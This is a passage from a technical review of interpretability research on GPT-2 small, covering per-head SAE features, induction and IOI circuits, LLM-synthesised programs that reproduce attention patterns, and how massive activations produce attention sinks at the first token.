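The features fall into families. Each induction feature predicts one particular token because that token followed the current one earlier in the text. Local context features stay active for a short stretch, such as a question, and high-level context features stay active through most of a text on some topic. GPT-2 small also has features for repeated tokens, for the next item in a sequence, for names and for suppressing a word. One layer 9 feature predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a", which is surprising because this seems like something an MLP would do.

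The most careful check of a single label was done on a two-layer model, where one feature predicts "board" by induction. The feature was reliable when strongly active but also activated weakly on other text. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature did not activate, and in these "board" was clearly not the right prediction. No feature in the GPT-2 small dictionaries was checked this way.

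### What the 144 heads write

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features in which it had the largest shares and looked for what they had in common.

Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly write features for single tokens and word pairs. From layer 4 the features become more abstract and cover groups of related verbs and phrases about reasoning, time or distance. Layer 9 has some of the most complex features. Head 9.2, for example, writes features about discrimination, feminism, safety and diagnoses of fatal illness. Layer 10 still has features for counterfactuals and tense, while layer 11 mostly handles grammar and common word pairs.

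Krzyzanowski mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied, so agreement between the method's descriptions and theirs is evidence for the method. The table compares some of these descriptions.

| Head | Label from circuits or screening | Its top ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Membership-testing | Nine concern repeated tokens |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token, disputed | Eight concern repeated tokens |
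| 4.11 | Previous-token | All concern the previous token |
| 8.8 | Year mover | Comparisons of quantity or time |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover, letter mover | Completions with a capital letter |
| 0.1 | Membership-testing | Six are variants of a feature for "of" |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Reasoning phrases such as "just because" |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical and spatial properties |
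| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |

The features written by the last four heads don't reflect the heads' earlier labels. The IOI roles of 7.9, 10.1 and 10.6 may be a small part of what these heads do on ordinary text, where sentences like the IOI prompts are rare. That explanation doesn't work for 0.1, which detects repeated tokens on Wikipedia too. Ten features may be too few to show everything it does.

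The paper describes 43 heads individually, including 21 of the 93 that had no established function. Head 8.1 seems to copy prepositions, 10.5 writes features for tense and counterfactuals, and 6.11 completes certain verbs and phrases. For nearly all of these heads, nobody has used ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on the head, so the evidence is closer to an attention score than to a circuit result.

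### Do nine heads in ten have several roles?

Fourteen heads each had ten closely related features. Kissane and colleagues infer that the other 130, about 90% of the model's heads, do at least two different things. Of those 130, eight had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest, and four had features in exactly two groups.

They regard 90% as a lower bound because ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single role. The eleventh might be unrelated, and one unrelated feature is enough to cast doubt on a single role.

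But the estimate could also be too high, because a feature with no clear meaning counts against a head just as an unrelated feature does. About a fifth of the sampled features had no clear meaning. If each feature independently has an 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten will be interpretable for only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of heads. So even if every head had a single role, only about 11% might pass the test, and 9.7% did.

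Unclear features can't explain the whole result, though. In layers 0, 2 and 4, 29 of the 30 sampled features were interpretable, so about 71% of single-role heads should pass. If all 36 heads in these layers had a single role, about 26 would pass, but only 14 heads passed in the entire model. Many heads in these layers must therefore write features with different meanings.

The count also depends on how broad a single role can be. Head 8.1 passed, although its features concern several prepositions. Head 5.10 failed because its ten features track different topics, but Kissane and colleagues say one could reasonably call it a general context head. Allowing one or two exceptions per head would also lower the estimate to 85%.

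A head's top ten features may include some to which it contributes little. For instance, head 1.8 appears to track long-range context, but its shares in those features are very small. The evidence that most heads write several kinds of features is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

He, Wang and colleagues cite the result as a failure to interpret more than 90% of the heads. This differs from the original claim, because a head with two well-understood roles would still count toward the 90%.

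Kissane and colleagues tested two possible roles of head 10.2 without using SAEs. Its top features had suggested that it copies a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and that it completes the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They wrote test prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both tasks, removing 10.2 raised the loss the most. Yamagiwa and colleagues also label 10.2 a backup name mover, which would be a third role.

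*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head with several roles shows that it matters but not which function it serves. Using separate prompts for the two tasks partly avoids this problem here. But 10.2 may still do one thing that helps with both, since each involves predicting short strings of characters. Kissane and colleagues also tested only this one head, so the result doesn't show how many of the other 129 would pass.

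### Long and short matches in layer 5

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. It wasn't clear why one layer would need two, but their features suggested a reason. The features of 5.1 mostly fire when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. Given "fork seven blue" and later "fork seven", the head attends to "blue". If only "seven" comes back, after some other word, it mostly ignores the match. Head 5.5 responds to both single-token matches and longer ones.

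Kissane and colleagues tested this on random tokens with matches of different lengths. Head 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 for one-token matches and rose above 0.7 for longer ones. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 for one-token matches.

They then found long matches in ordinary text and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The heads' direct effects on the output differ in the same way. Head 5.1's contribution to the correct token's logit rises sharply when the match is longer than one token, while head 5.5's stays fairly constant.

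The standard screening test repeats an entire run of tokens, so it can't separate the two heads. Almost every position in the second copy has a long match, which suits 5.1 and helps explain its score of 0.94. On ordinary text, where many matches are short, 5.1 behaves much less like a typical induction head.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) had already found long-prefix induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. Both induction heads in that model showed this behaviour, whereas the heads in GPT-2 small specialise.

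### The IOI position signal depends on "and"

Wang and colleagues had left open how the induction heads in the IOI circuit signal where the repeated name first occurred. To find this signal, Kissane and colleagues removed features from their layer 5 dictionary one at a time at the second " John" and measured the logit difference. Hundreds of features fired there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. All three respond to a repeated token whose earlier copy was next to "and". Two of them mark a token that first came before "and", as " John" does in "When John and Mary went to the store". The third marks a name that first came after "and", as in "When Mary and John went to the store".

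So the signal might encode only which side of "and" the name was on, not its position in the sentence. To test this without SAEs, the researchers ran a second prompt with different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two copies of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second copy of the name in this prompt and put them into the original run. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%.

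Changing only " and" to " alongside" in the second prompt brought this down to 43%. The results for other words varied:

| Replacement for " and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| " plus" | 68% |
| " with" | 47% |
| " alongside" | 43% |
| "," | 35% |
| " besides" | 33% |
| " including" | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the signal depends solely on the name's position relative to "and". This is probably a little too strong, since " plus" preserves more than half of the effect and no replacement removes it completely. Some of the remaining effect may come from the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3, which this experiment leaves unchanged. Still, "and" clearly matters more than the names or the distance between them. The original IOI templates all use "and", so scores on them could not have shown this.

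Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small and also found features tied to "and". In their example prompts, the model uses mostly the same heads for both name orders but completely different features, so a list of heads makes the two cases look like one mechanism.

Kissane and colleagues also followed the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Across 100 prompts, eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in this path's effect on 9.9's attention. When the repeated name came after "and", the signal shifted 9.9's attention away from the name in that position, as the label "S-inhibition" suggests. But in the half of the prompts where the repeated name came before "and", the signal shifted 9.9's attention towards the other name, so these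 heads work partly by pointing to the right answer.

They couldn't trace the whole circuit this way. Substituting in the SAEs for layers 1 to 6 preserves the model's behaviour on IOI, but those for layers 0, 7 and 8 clearly lower the logit difference. The SAEs for the last layers raise it and distort the model's other predictions, possibly because they lack features for the negative name movers. Layers 7 to 11 contain the S-inhibition heads and all the name movers, so the SAEs are least reliable where most of the circuit's heads are.

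### What the features leave out

The inventory deliberately looks at features that depend mainly on one head, so it can miss what heads do together. He, Wang and colleagues estimated how common this is in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of about 6,000 simple heads that can each write in only one direction, and traced these back to the layer's twelve original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The paper's main text gives the share from several heads as only 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown.) If GPT-2 small is similar, descriptions of single heads leave out a large part of what its attention layers do.

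A bigger gap is that the features don't explain why a head attends where it does, only what it writes afterward. Knowing that head 8.1 copies prepositions isn't enough to predict which one it will copy from a long paragraph, or when it will copy none. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among what they leave unexplained.

In principle, features can help with this too. If SAEs describe the residual stream at positions $i$ and $j$, the attention score between them breaks down into pairs of features. Leaving LayerNorm aside,

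$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)\;d_a^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_b+\text{remainder}$$

The remainder covers biases, position vectors and whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Ge and colleagues applied this to a text that contains "video in WebM" twice. At the second "Web", head 5.1 attends to the first "M". The largest terms pair a feature for "Web" at the current token with features at "M" that indicate the previous token was "Web". These features at "M" come mainly from head 2.2. This is the standard account of induction. But head 5.1 normally needs at least two matching tokens, so a match on "Web" alone should not be enough, and these terms leave out what distinguishes it from head 5.5.

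Ge and colleagues also found a role for head 1.1, which isn't among the 51 labelled heads. It attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, and carries the information that the text is inside them. Each of these explanations covers one behaviour on a few inputs, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis might not generalize.

Other researchers have tried to simplify the scores themselves. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that the signals between heads on IOI often use only a few singular vectors of the heads' matrices. The replacement heads of He, Wang and colleagues write in one direction each, but their queries and keys still need 64 numbers, as many as in the original heads, because performance dropped sharply with fewer. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that some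 heads in a similar replacement were interpretable, but that they could not resolve the difficulties in training it.

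## Replacing attention patterns with short programs

The SAE features describe what each head writes but not how it selects the tokens it attends to. To explain that selection, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict each head's attention pattern from the text alone. Unlike a vague label such as "copies prepositions", a program can be run to produce exact attention weights, which researchers can put into GPT-2 small in place of the head's own.

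### How a language model writes the programs

Hayes and colleagues recorded every head's attention on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. For each head they built a prompt of about 4,000 tokens that lists some of the head's attention weights and the tokens they connect. The prompt for head 0.1 includes the sentence "'He followed me everywhere!' Lily said with a smile." Every token in that sentence attends almost entirely to itself, with weights from 0.97 to 1.00.

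The function requested in the prompt takes a sentence and returns a matrix of attention weights, with one row per token. Each row must sum to 1, and no token may attend to a later token. The function can call spaCy and NLTK, two software libraries that identify parts of speech and grammatical relations.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs. Hayes and colleagues compared each program's pattern $\hat A$ with the head's real pattern $A$, using

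$$\mathrm{JSD}(A,\hat A)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat A\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+\hat A)$$

This is zero when the two patterns are identical. They then gave Claude the examples on which the program did best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on held-out stories.

The library of programs covers all 1,664 attention heads in GPT-2 small, BERT-base, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. It cost about $150, or nine cents a head. The study of head 10.7 alone may have taken nine person-months.

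### How well the programs fit

The main measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the attention that the two patterns share by the attention that either of them contains:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Take an invented head on a three-token text, and a program that makes every token attend to the first:

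$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The smaller entries sum to $1+0.8+0.7=2.5$ and the larger ones to $1+1+0.2+1+0.1+0.2=3.5$, so the IoU is 0.71. The first row is always correct because the first token can attend only to itself.

Because every row sums to one, the IoU depends only on the share $m$ of attention that the program puts in the wrong place:

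$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

Here the program misplaces 0.5 out of 3, or a sixth.

For GPT-2 small, Hayes and colleagues report a mean IoU of 69% when each head gets its best-fitting program from the library. Their appendix gives 61% for what seems to be the same quantity. A program that scores 69% misplaces 18% of its head's attention, and one that scores 61% misplaces 24%.

For 138 of the 144 heads (95.8%), a program Claude wrote for another head fit better than the one it wrote for that head. When matched to the heads they were written for, the programs average only 46%. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to fit several heads. It also means that the good fits came mostly from trying many programs on every head, rather than from Claude working out what each head does from that head's examples.

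A program that always picks the first token can already score well. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured GPT-2 small's attention on Wikipedia sentences and found that 57% of it went to the first token. If a head puts a share $p$ of its attention there, the program's IoU is $p/(2-p)$. For a head with the average share, this is 40%, and the mean IoU over all heads is higher because their shares differ. Some heads put more than 97% of their attention on the first token, so the program scores above 94% on them.

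The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the programs written to order, at 46%, may do little better than one line of code. The best programs in the library clearly beat that line. For overlap, Hayes and colleagues use baselines that are easier to beat, which attend to random tokens, to one randomly chosen position, or evenly to everything.

### What kinds of programs fit each layer

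Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six categories. Programs that attend mainly to the first token dominate GPT-2 small's early layers. Programs based on syntax make up a larger share in the middle layers, and linguistic and discourse functions appear in deeper layers. The programs generally fit the later layers better than the early ones.

Vig and Belinkov's measurements support the part about syntax. They left out attention to the first token and calculated how much of the rest connected words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. The share was highest in the middle layers. They also found that the five heads that attend most to determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

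The early layers are harder to reconcile with Vig and Belinkov's finding that heads there pay little attention to the first token. Part of the mismatch may arise because every head is assigned its best-fitting program, even if none fits well. The categories are also coarse. Hayes and colleagues warn that programs in the same category may treat other tokens differently, so a "first-token" program could still direct much of its attention elsewhere.

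### Running GPT-2 small with the programs

To test a program inside the model, Hayes and colleagues replace the head's attention weights with the program's matrix and leave the OV circuit in place. The head still moves the information that its own weights extract from the real residual stream, but the program determines which tokens that information comes from. They replace heads in order of fit, starting with the best.

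On TinyStories, perplexity rises slowly as programs replace more heads. Across the models they tested, Hayes and colleagues report that programs can replace as many as 25% of heads with a 16% increase in perplexity. In GPT-2 small, 25% would be 36 heads. A 16% increase in perplexity adds about 0.15 to the loss and lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 14%. Replacing heads with a simple positional baseline raises perplexity far more, by over 1,000% in TinyLlama after only 5% of heads are replaced.

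Programs that fit better, as measured by IoU, raise perplexity less, and the rank correlation between the two is stronger than 0.9 in every model. This may be partly because the heads that are easiest to imitate also matter least.

Hayes and colleagues then tested the models with replaced heads on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But the result could also mean that answering the questions hardly depends on these heads. Some models scored higher when a small share of the heads was replaced, which Hayes and colleagues suggest may be a pruning effect.

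They also gave heads random programs from the wrong category. GPT-2 small's accuracy with these, averaged over three runs, was often close to guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing | 25% of heads replaced | 50% of heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 36.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% |
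| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 56.0% |

The COPA score goes up as more heads get the wrong program. This may be due to sampling error, which is about three percentage points with 200 questions.

This control may be too easy or too hard to beat. A wrong pattern makes a head bring in information from the wrong tokens, which can do more harm than removing the head, so the right programs should beat it easily. But the wrong programs may resemble the right ones. Hayes and colleagues required the average patterns of different categories to have an IoU below 0.4, and the categories failed this check in all three models they examined, including GPT-2 small.

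Good benchmark scores after replacing a head's attention pattern don't show that the substitute follows the head's logic. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced attention matrices in several pretrained transformers with constant ones, which were averaged over many inputs and so didn't depend on the text being processed. Replacing half of the matrices caused little or no loss on six tasks, and replacing all of them lowered performance by 8% on average.

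The heads that attend mostly to the first token may be particularly easy to remove. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted such heads from newer models. At a pruning ratio of 25%, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so perplexity is the more sensitive test. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, starting with the heads that programs fit best means replacing many that contribute little to benchmark accuracy.

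### Why a good fit may miss the mechanism

For example, on the sentence about Lily, a program that makes every token attend to itself would match head 0.1 with an IoU of about 98%. Balogh found that this head attends from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, but no word in that sentence occurs twice. The program would miss the behaviour that gave the head its label, yet its IoU would drop very little on any text with few repeats.

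The same could happen with induction heads. When head 5.1 finds no match, it probably attends to the first token, so a first-token program would fit it well in those cases. IoU weights every token equally, so rare cases in which a head does something important have little effect on the score.

A pattern can also fit two explanations. Head 4.11 has 42% of its attention between grammatically related words, the highest share of any head in GPT-2 small. Its attention also varies least with the content of the text, because it nearly always attends to the previous token. Neighbouring words in Vig and Belinkov's sentences are grammatically related 42% of the time, which accounts for the whole result. A positional program fits this head much better than a grammatical one would, but for a less regular head the scores might not distinguish the two.

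The programs can also use information that the head doesn't have. They receive the whole sentence, so a program that calls spaCy can use later words to parse earlier ones, while GPT-2's heads can only use the text so far. spaCy's parser is a trained model, so a program that calls it may be ten lines long and still depend on a lot of computation that nobody has shown to resemble anything in GPT-2.

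Heads in later layers respond to what earlier layers have written. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the "a". When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A program that reads only the text could in principle predict this, but it would also have to reproduce what the earlier head computed.

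Examples can suggest too broad a rule, even for a simple behaviour. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". In the examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A program for GPT-2 small could make similar mistakes that children's stories would never expose. The benchmarks use other kinds of text, but they measure the model's answers, not whether each program still predicts its head's attention.

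### Connecting attention to what a head writes

Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would replace only the query and key matrices, which hold half of the head's weights (98,304 of 196,608). Across all 144 heads, these matrices hold about 14 million of the 85 million parameters in the layers.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe both halves together. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when its features are active. For example, one feature of head 0.0 is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. To find such rules, they used the QK circuit to calculate which pairs of input features attract attention, and the OV circuit to calculate which of those raise the output feature. The rules therefore come from the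 head's weights, whereas Hayes and colleagues' programs come from examples of its behaviour.

About 100 rules of this form describe most features fairly well. The test was easier than one on ordinary text, though, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages where a feature was strongest from 100 where it was inactive.

Some features also depend on what is absent. One is active at "com" after "://" in a web address, but an earlier "twitter" draws the attention away and suppresses the feature. Someone who reads only the examples that activate the feature most strongly is unlikely to notice this. Friedman and colleagues tested such rules in the first layer by adding the distracting word to the start of a passage up to four times. The feature weakened as they added more copies. Other features depend on counts, such as one in head 0.10 that tends to be stronger when "games" appears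 several times.

The rules fit worse in the higher layers, while Hayes and colleagues' programs fit better there. Both results could be true if late heads attend mostly to the first token and only occasionally to others. A program would get most of the attention right by predicting the first token, but the features would depend on the occasions when a head attends elsewhere.

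## Extreme coordinates and attention to the first token

Many of GPT-2 small's heads put so much of their attention on the first token that a program that always picks that token fits them. Part of the cause is outside the heads, in a few coordinates of the residual stream that have very large values at the first position.

### Spikes at the first position

Wang ranked the stream's 768 coordinates by root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) and found that 447 and 138 are the largest. Most of their size comes from the first position. In the blog post *the curious case of the bos token* (2025), Dial followed coordinate 447 through the model and found that it reaches about 3,000 there, while values at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller. Most of the growth happens in the MLP of layer 2.

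Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave these spikes their name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count an activation as massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The spikes appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle ones and disappear in the last. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, while some larger models also have them at the first full stop or at words like "and".

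Heavy attention to the first token occurs in most of the same layers. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured it on 300 passages of 40 tokens from film reviews, maths problems and code. In layers 3 to 10, tokens in the second half of a passage put an average of 0.563 of their attention on the first position, compared with 0.034 if they spread it evenly. This effect is weaker in the first three layers and the last.

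LayerNorm scales the extreme coordinate down to a size the attention heads can use. If one coordinate has the value $a$ and the other 767 are close to zero, the standard deviation is about $a/\sqrt{768}$, or $a/27.7$. For $a=3000$ the divisor is 108, which agrees with Dial's observation that LayerNorm shrinks the spike by a factor of roughly 100. The normalised value is then about 27.7 however large $a$ is, and the other coordinates shrink to nearly zero. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first position, whatever the first token is.

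Single coordinates would not stand out if the model used an arbitrary basis. As researchers at Anthropic point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a large feature would then contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate, or 3.6% in GPT-2 small. Something in the model or its training must therefore favour individual coordinates. Dial suspects that the optimiser's momentum terms cause the spike, because it fell from 3,000 to 1,000 when he reset the optimiser and continued training the released model. This is only weak evidence, since other parts of the training set-up also changed.

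### How outliers distort similarity

Researchers first noticed outlier coordinates because the outliers distorted comparisons between words. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traced the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, to position vectors and LayerNorm. It left the source of GPT-2's outliers an open question.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, then studied four models, including GPT-2 small. They sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each pair's cosine similarity into contributions from individual coordinates:

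$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{d=1}^{768}\frac{u_dv_d}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They also measured how well Euclidean distances between tokens could be predicted after removing the three coordinates with the highest variance.

| Layers passed | Average cosine similarity | Share from top three coordinates | Variation in distance explained without three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 16% | 99.6% |
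| 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 67% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 70% | 25.7% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 74% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 0.47 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 97.4% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 33.3% |

At the end of the model, the vectors for two random tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.89, and three of the 768 coordinates supply 97% of it.

The distance results fit the account of the spikes. The sharpest drop comes at the third layer (layer 2, counting from zero), where Dial found the jump in coordinate 447. Through the middle layers, removing one coordinate leaves at least 99% of the variation explained, but removing three leaves almost none, probably because several coordinates spike together at the first position and any one of them is enough to set it apart. In passages of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token, but those pairs could produce nearly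 all the variation in distance.

The recovery after eleven layers fits less well. The paper also lists the same figures for removing three coordinates as for removing five, in every layer of all four models, so one set may be a copying error.

Timkey and van Schijndel kept any one coordinate from dominating by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting similarities agreed better with human judgements in nearly every layer, and the late layers no longer looked worse than the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix GPT-2's last layer, because the outliers there also vary a great deal.

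### How the first position attracts attention

The connection between the spikes and the attention depends on small bias terms that the basic formula for a head leaves out. With the biases restored, a head computes $q_i=W_Qx_i+b_Q$ and $k_j=W_Kx_j+b_K$, and the score has four terms:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\underbrace{W_Qx_i\cdot W_Kx_j}_{\text{both tokens}}+\underbrace{W_Qx_i\cdot b_K}_{\text{attending token}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{b_Q\cdot W_Kx_j}}_{\textbf{target token}}+\underbrace{b_Q\cdot b_K}_{\text{constant}}$$

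The second and fourth terms are the same for every target, so the softmax cancels them. The first term measures how well the two tokens match. The third term, in bold, gives each target a fixed bonus regardless of which token is attending. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in most of the middle and later layers, this bonus is much larger at the first position than anywhere else.

In a hypothetical case where all other positions have equal attention scores after division by $\sqrt{64}$, a bonus of 5 points would give the first position $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of any other. The last token in a 40-token passage would then put 79% of its attention on the first token.

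Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the bonus back to the input in these steps:

1. The model adds the position vector $p_1$ to the first token's embedding.
2. The first MLP processes the sum. Its effect is close to adding a fixed vector, $\mathrm{EPE}_1=p_1+\mathrm{MLP}_0(p_1)$, which they call the effective positional encoding.
3. This vector is near zero on most coordinates and very large on 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
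4. In each later head, the vector $W_K^{\top}b_Q$ tends to be large on the same three coordinates.
5. The bonus is the dot product of $W_K^{\top}b_Q$ with the normalised stream, so large numbers meet large numbers and the first position gets a high score.

The approximation in step 2 is good for the MLP itself. The difference between the MLP's outputs with and without the position vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with $\mathrm{EPE}_1$. Including the first layer's attention and normalisation lowered the median similarity to 0.76, so the formula misses part of what the whole layer does. A separate comparison of directions supports step 4. The vector $W_K\,\mathrm{EPE}_j$ points the same way as the query bias for the first position and mostly the opposite way for every other position.

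Dial credits the layer 2 MLP, while Ran-Milo and colleagues credit the layer 0 MLP. Both could be right, because the first MLP may pick out the coordinates and a later one may enlarge them. This would fit Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that later MLPs process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

### Breaking the mechanism

To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and measured attention to the first position again.

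| Change | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Exchange the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key columns for 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65.2% |
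| Control: zero three random key columns | 0.563 | 100% |
| Control: exchange the raw position signals | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Control: zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |

The results show most clearly that the sink depends on the token's position rather than its identity. Replacing one position vector removes the sink completely, while deleting the first word's own embedding has no effect. The control with random key columns shows that the three outlier coordinates are special.

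Two of the tests give weaker evidence. Skipping every MLP damages the whole model, so a smaller sink could have many causes. The raw-position control changes only the part of the first MLP's output that lies along the raw position vectors. If that part is small, the exchange would change little, regardless of what the later layers use.

The query bias can't be the whole explanation, since 45% of the attention remains without it, about seven times an even spread. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge other contributors but don't identify them. One candidate is the first term of the score. Timkey and van Schijndel found that tokens after the first position have an average cosine similarity of 0.62 in most of GPT-2's layers. $W_Qx_i$ therefore probably has a part that is much the same for every token and works like a second bias. Dial found that almost all queries from layer 4 onwards point towards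 the key direction for coordinate 447. When he increased the normalised spike by just 0.1, attention to the first token rose in 99.9% of cases across heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. Individual neurons can also raise a head's attention to this token, as the next section describes.

This circuit is specific to models built like GPT-2, but sinks also form in models without query biases, without position vectors and even without MLPs, so training must be able to produce them in several ways. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations in larger models arise mainly in the feed-forward block of one layer, which resembles the jump in GPT-2 small.

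### Does the first token switch heads off?

The usual explanation of why sinks form is that a head often has nothing useful to add but still has to attend somewhere. If the first position's value vector is close to zero, attending there has almost no effect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes this as a gate. With $v_1\approx0$,

$$\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j\approx(1-A_{i1})\sum_{2\le j\le i}\tilde A_{ij}v_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{i1}}$$

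The second sum is what the head would output if the first position didn't exist. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token operates at a tenth of full strength, so a head can be partly on.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes how such a switch formed in a one-layer model. The head had to copy a token after certain triggers and do nothing otherwise. It learned to attend to the start token when there was no trigger, and the start token's value vector became smaller than any other token's. The pattern kept strengthening during training long after the model had nearly mastered the task.

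Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve a task of this kind. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer model, as the worst-case error goes to zero, the attention to the start token must approach one at every non-trigger position. If some of that attention went to ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, and the model couldn't then output their average at the trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

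For GPT-2 small, the best support comes from Dial, who found that in the middle layers the first position's value vectors are much shorter than those of other positions. The first position's keys are shorter too, so it draws attention because of their direction, not their length.

There are other accounts of what sinks do:

- **A constant bias.** Sun and colleagues argue that models use the first token to add a fixed vector to a head's output. In LLaMA2-7B, what heads carried from the sink tokens was nearly identical across positions and similar across different texts.
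- **Broadcasting.** Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that some sinks in vision models have value vectors of normal length and send the same information to every position. Others have vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these to zero changes little.
- **A reference point.** Ruscio (2025) suggests that sinks give a model a stable coordinate system. Part of that argument relies on rotary position encoding, which leaves the first token unrotated and which GPT-2 doesn't use.

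The bias and off-switch accounts differ mainly over the length of the first token's value vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector is shorter than average but not zero, which favours the off-switch account without settling the question, and the answer may differ between heads. Fesser and colleagues' tests would settle it for each head, though they applied them to vision models.

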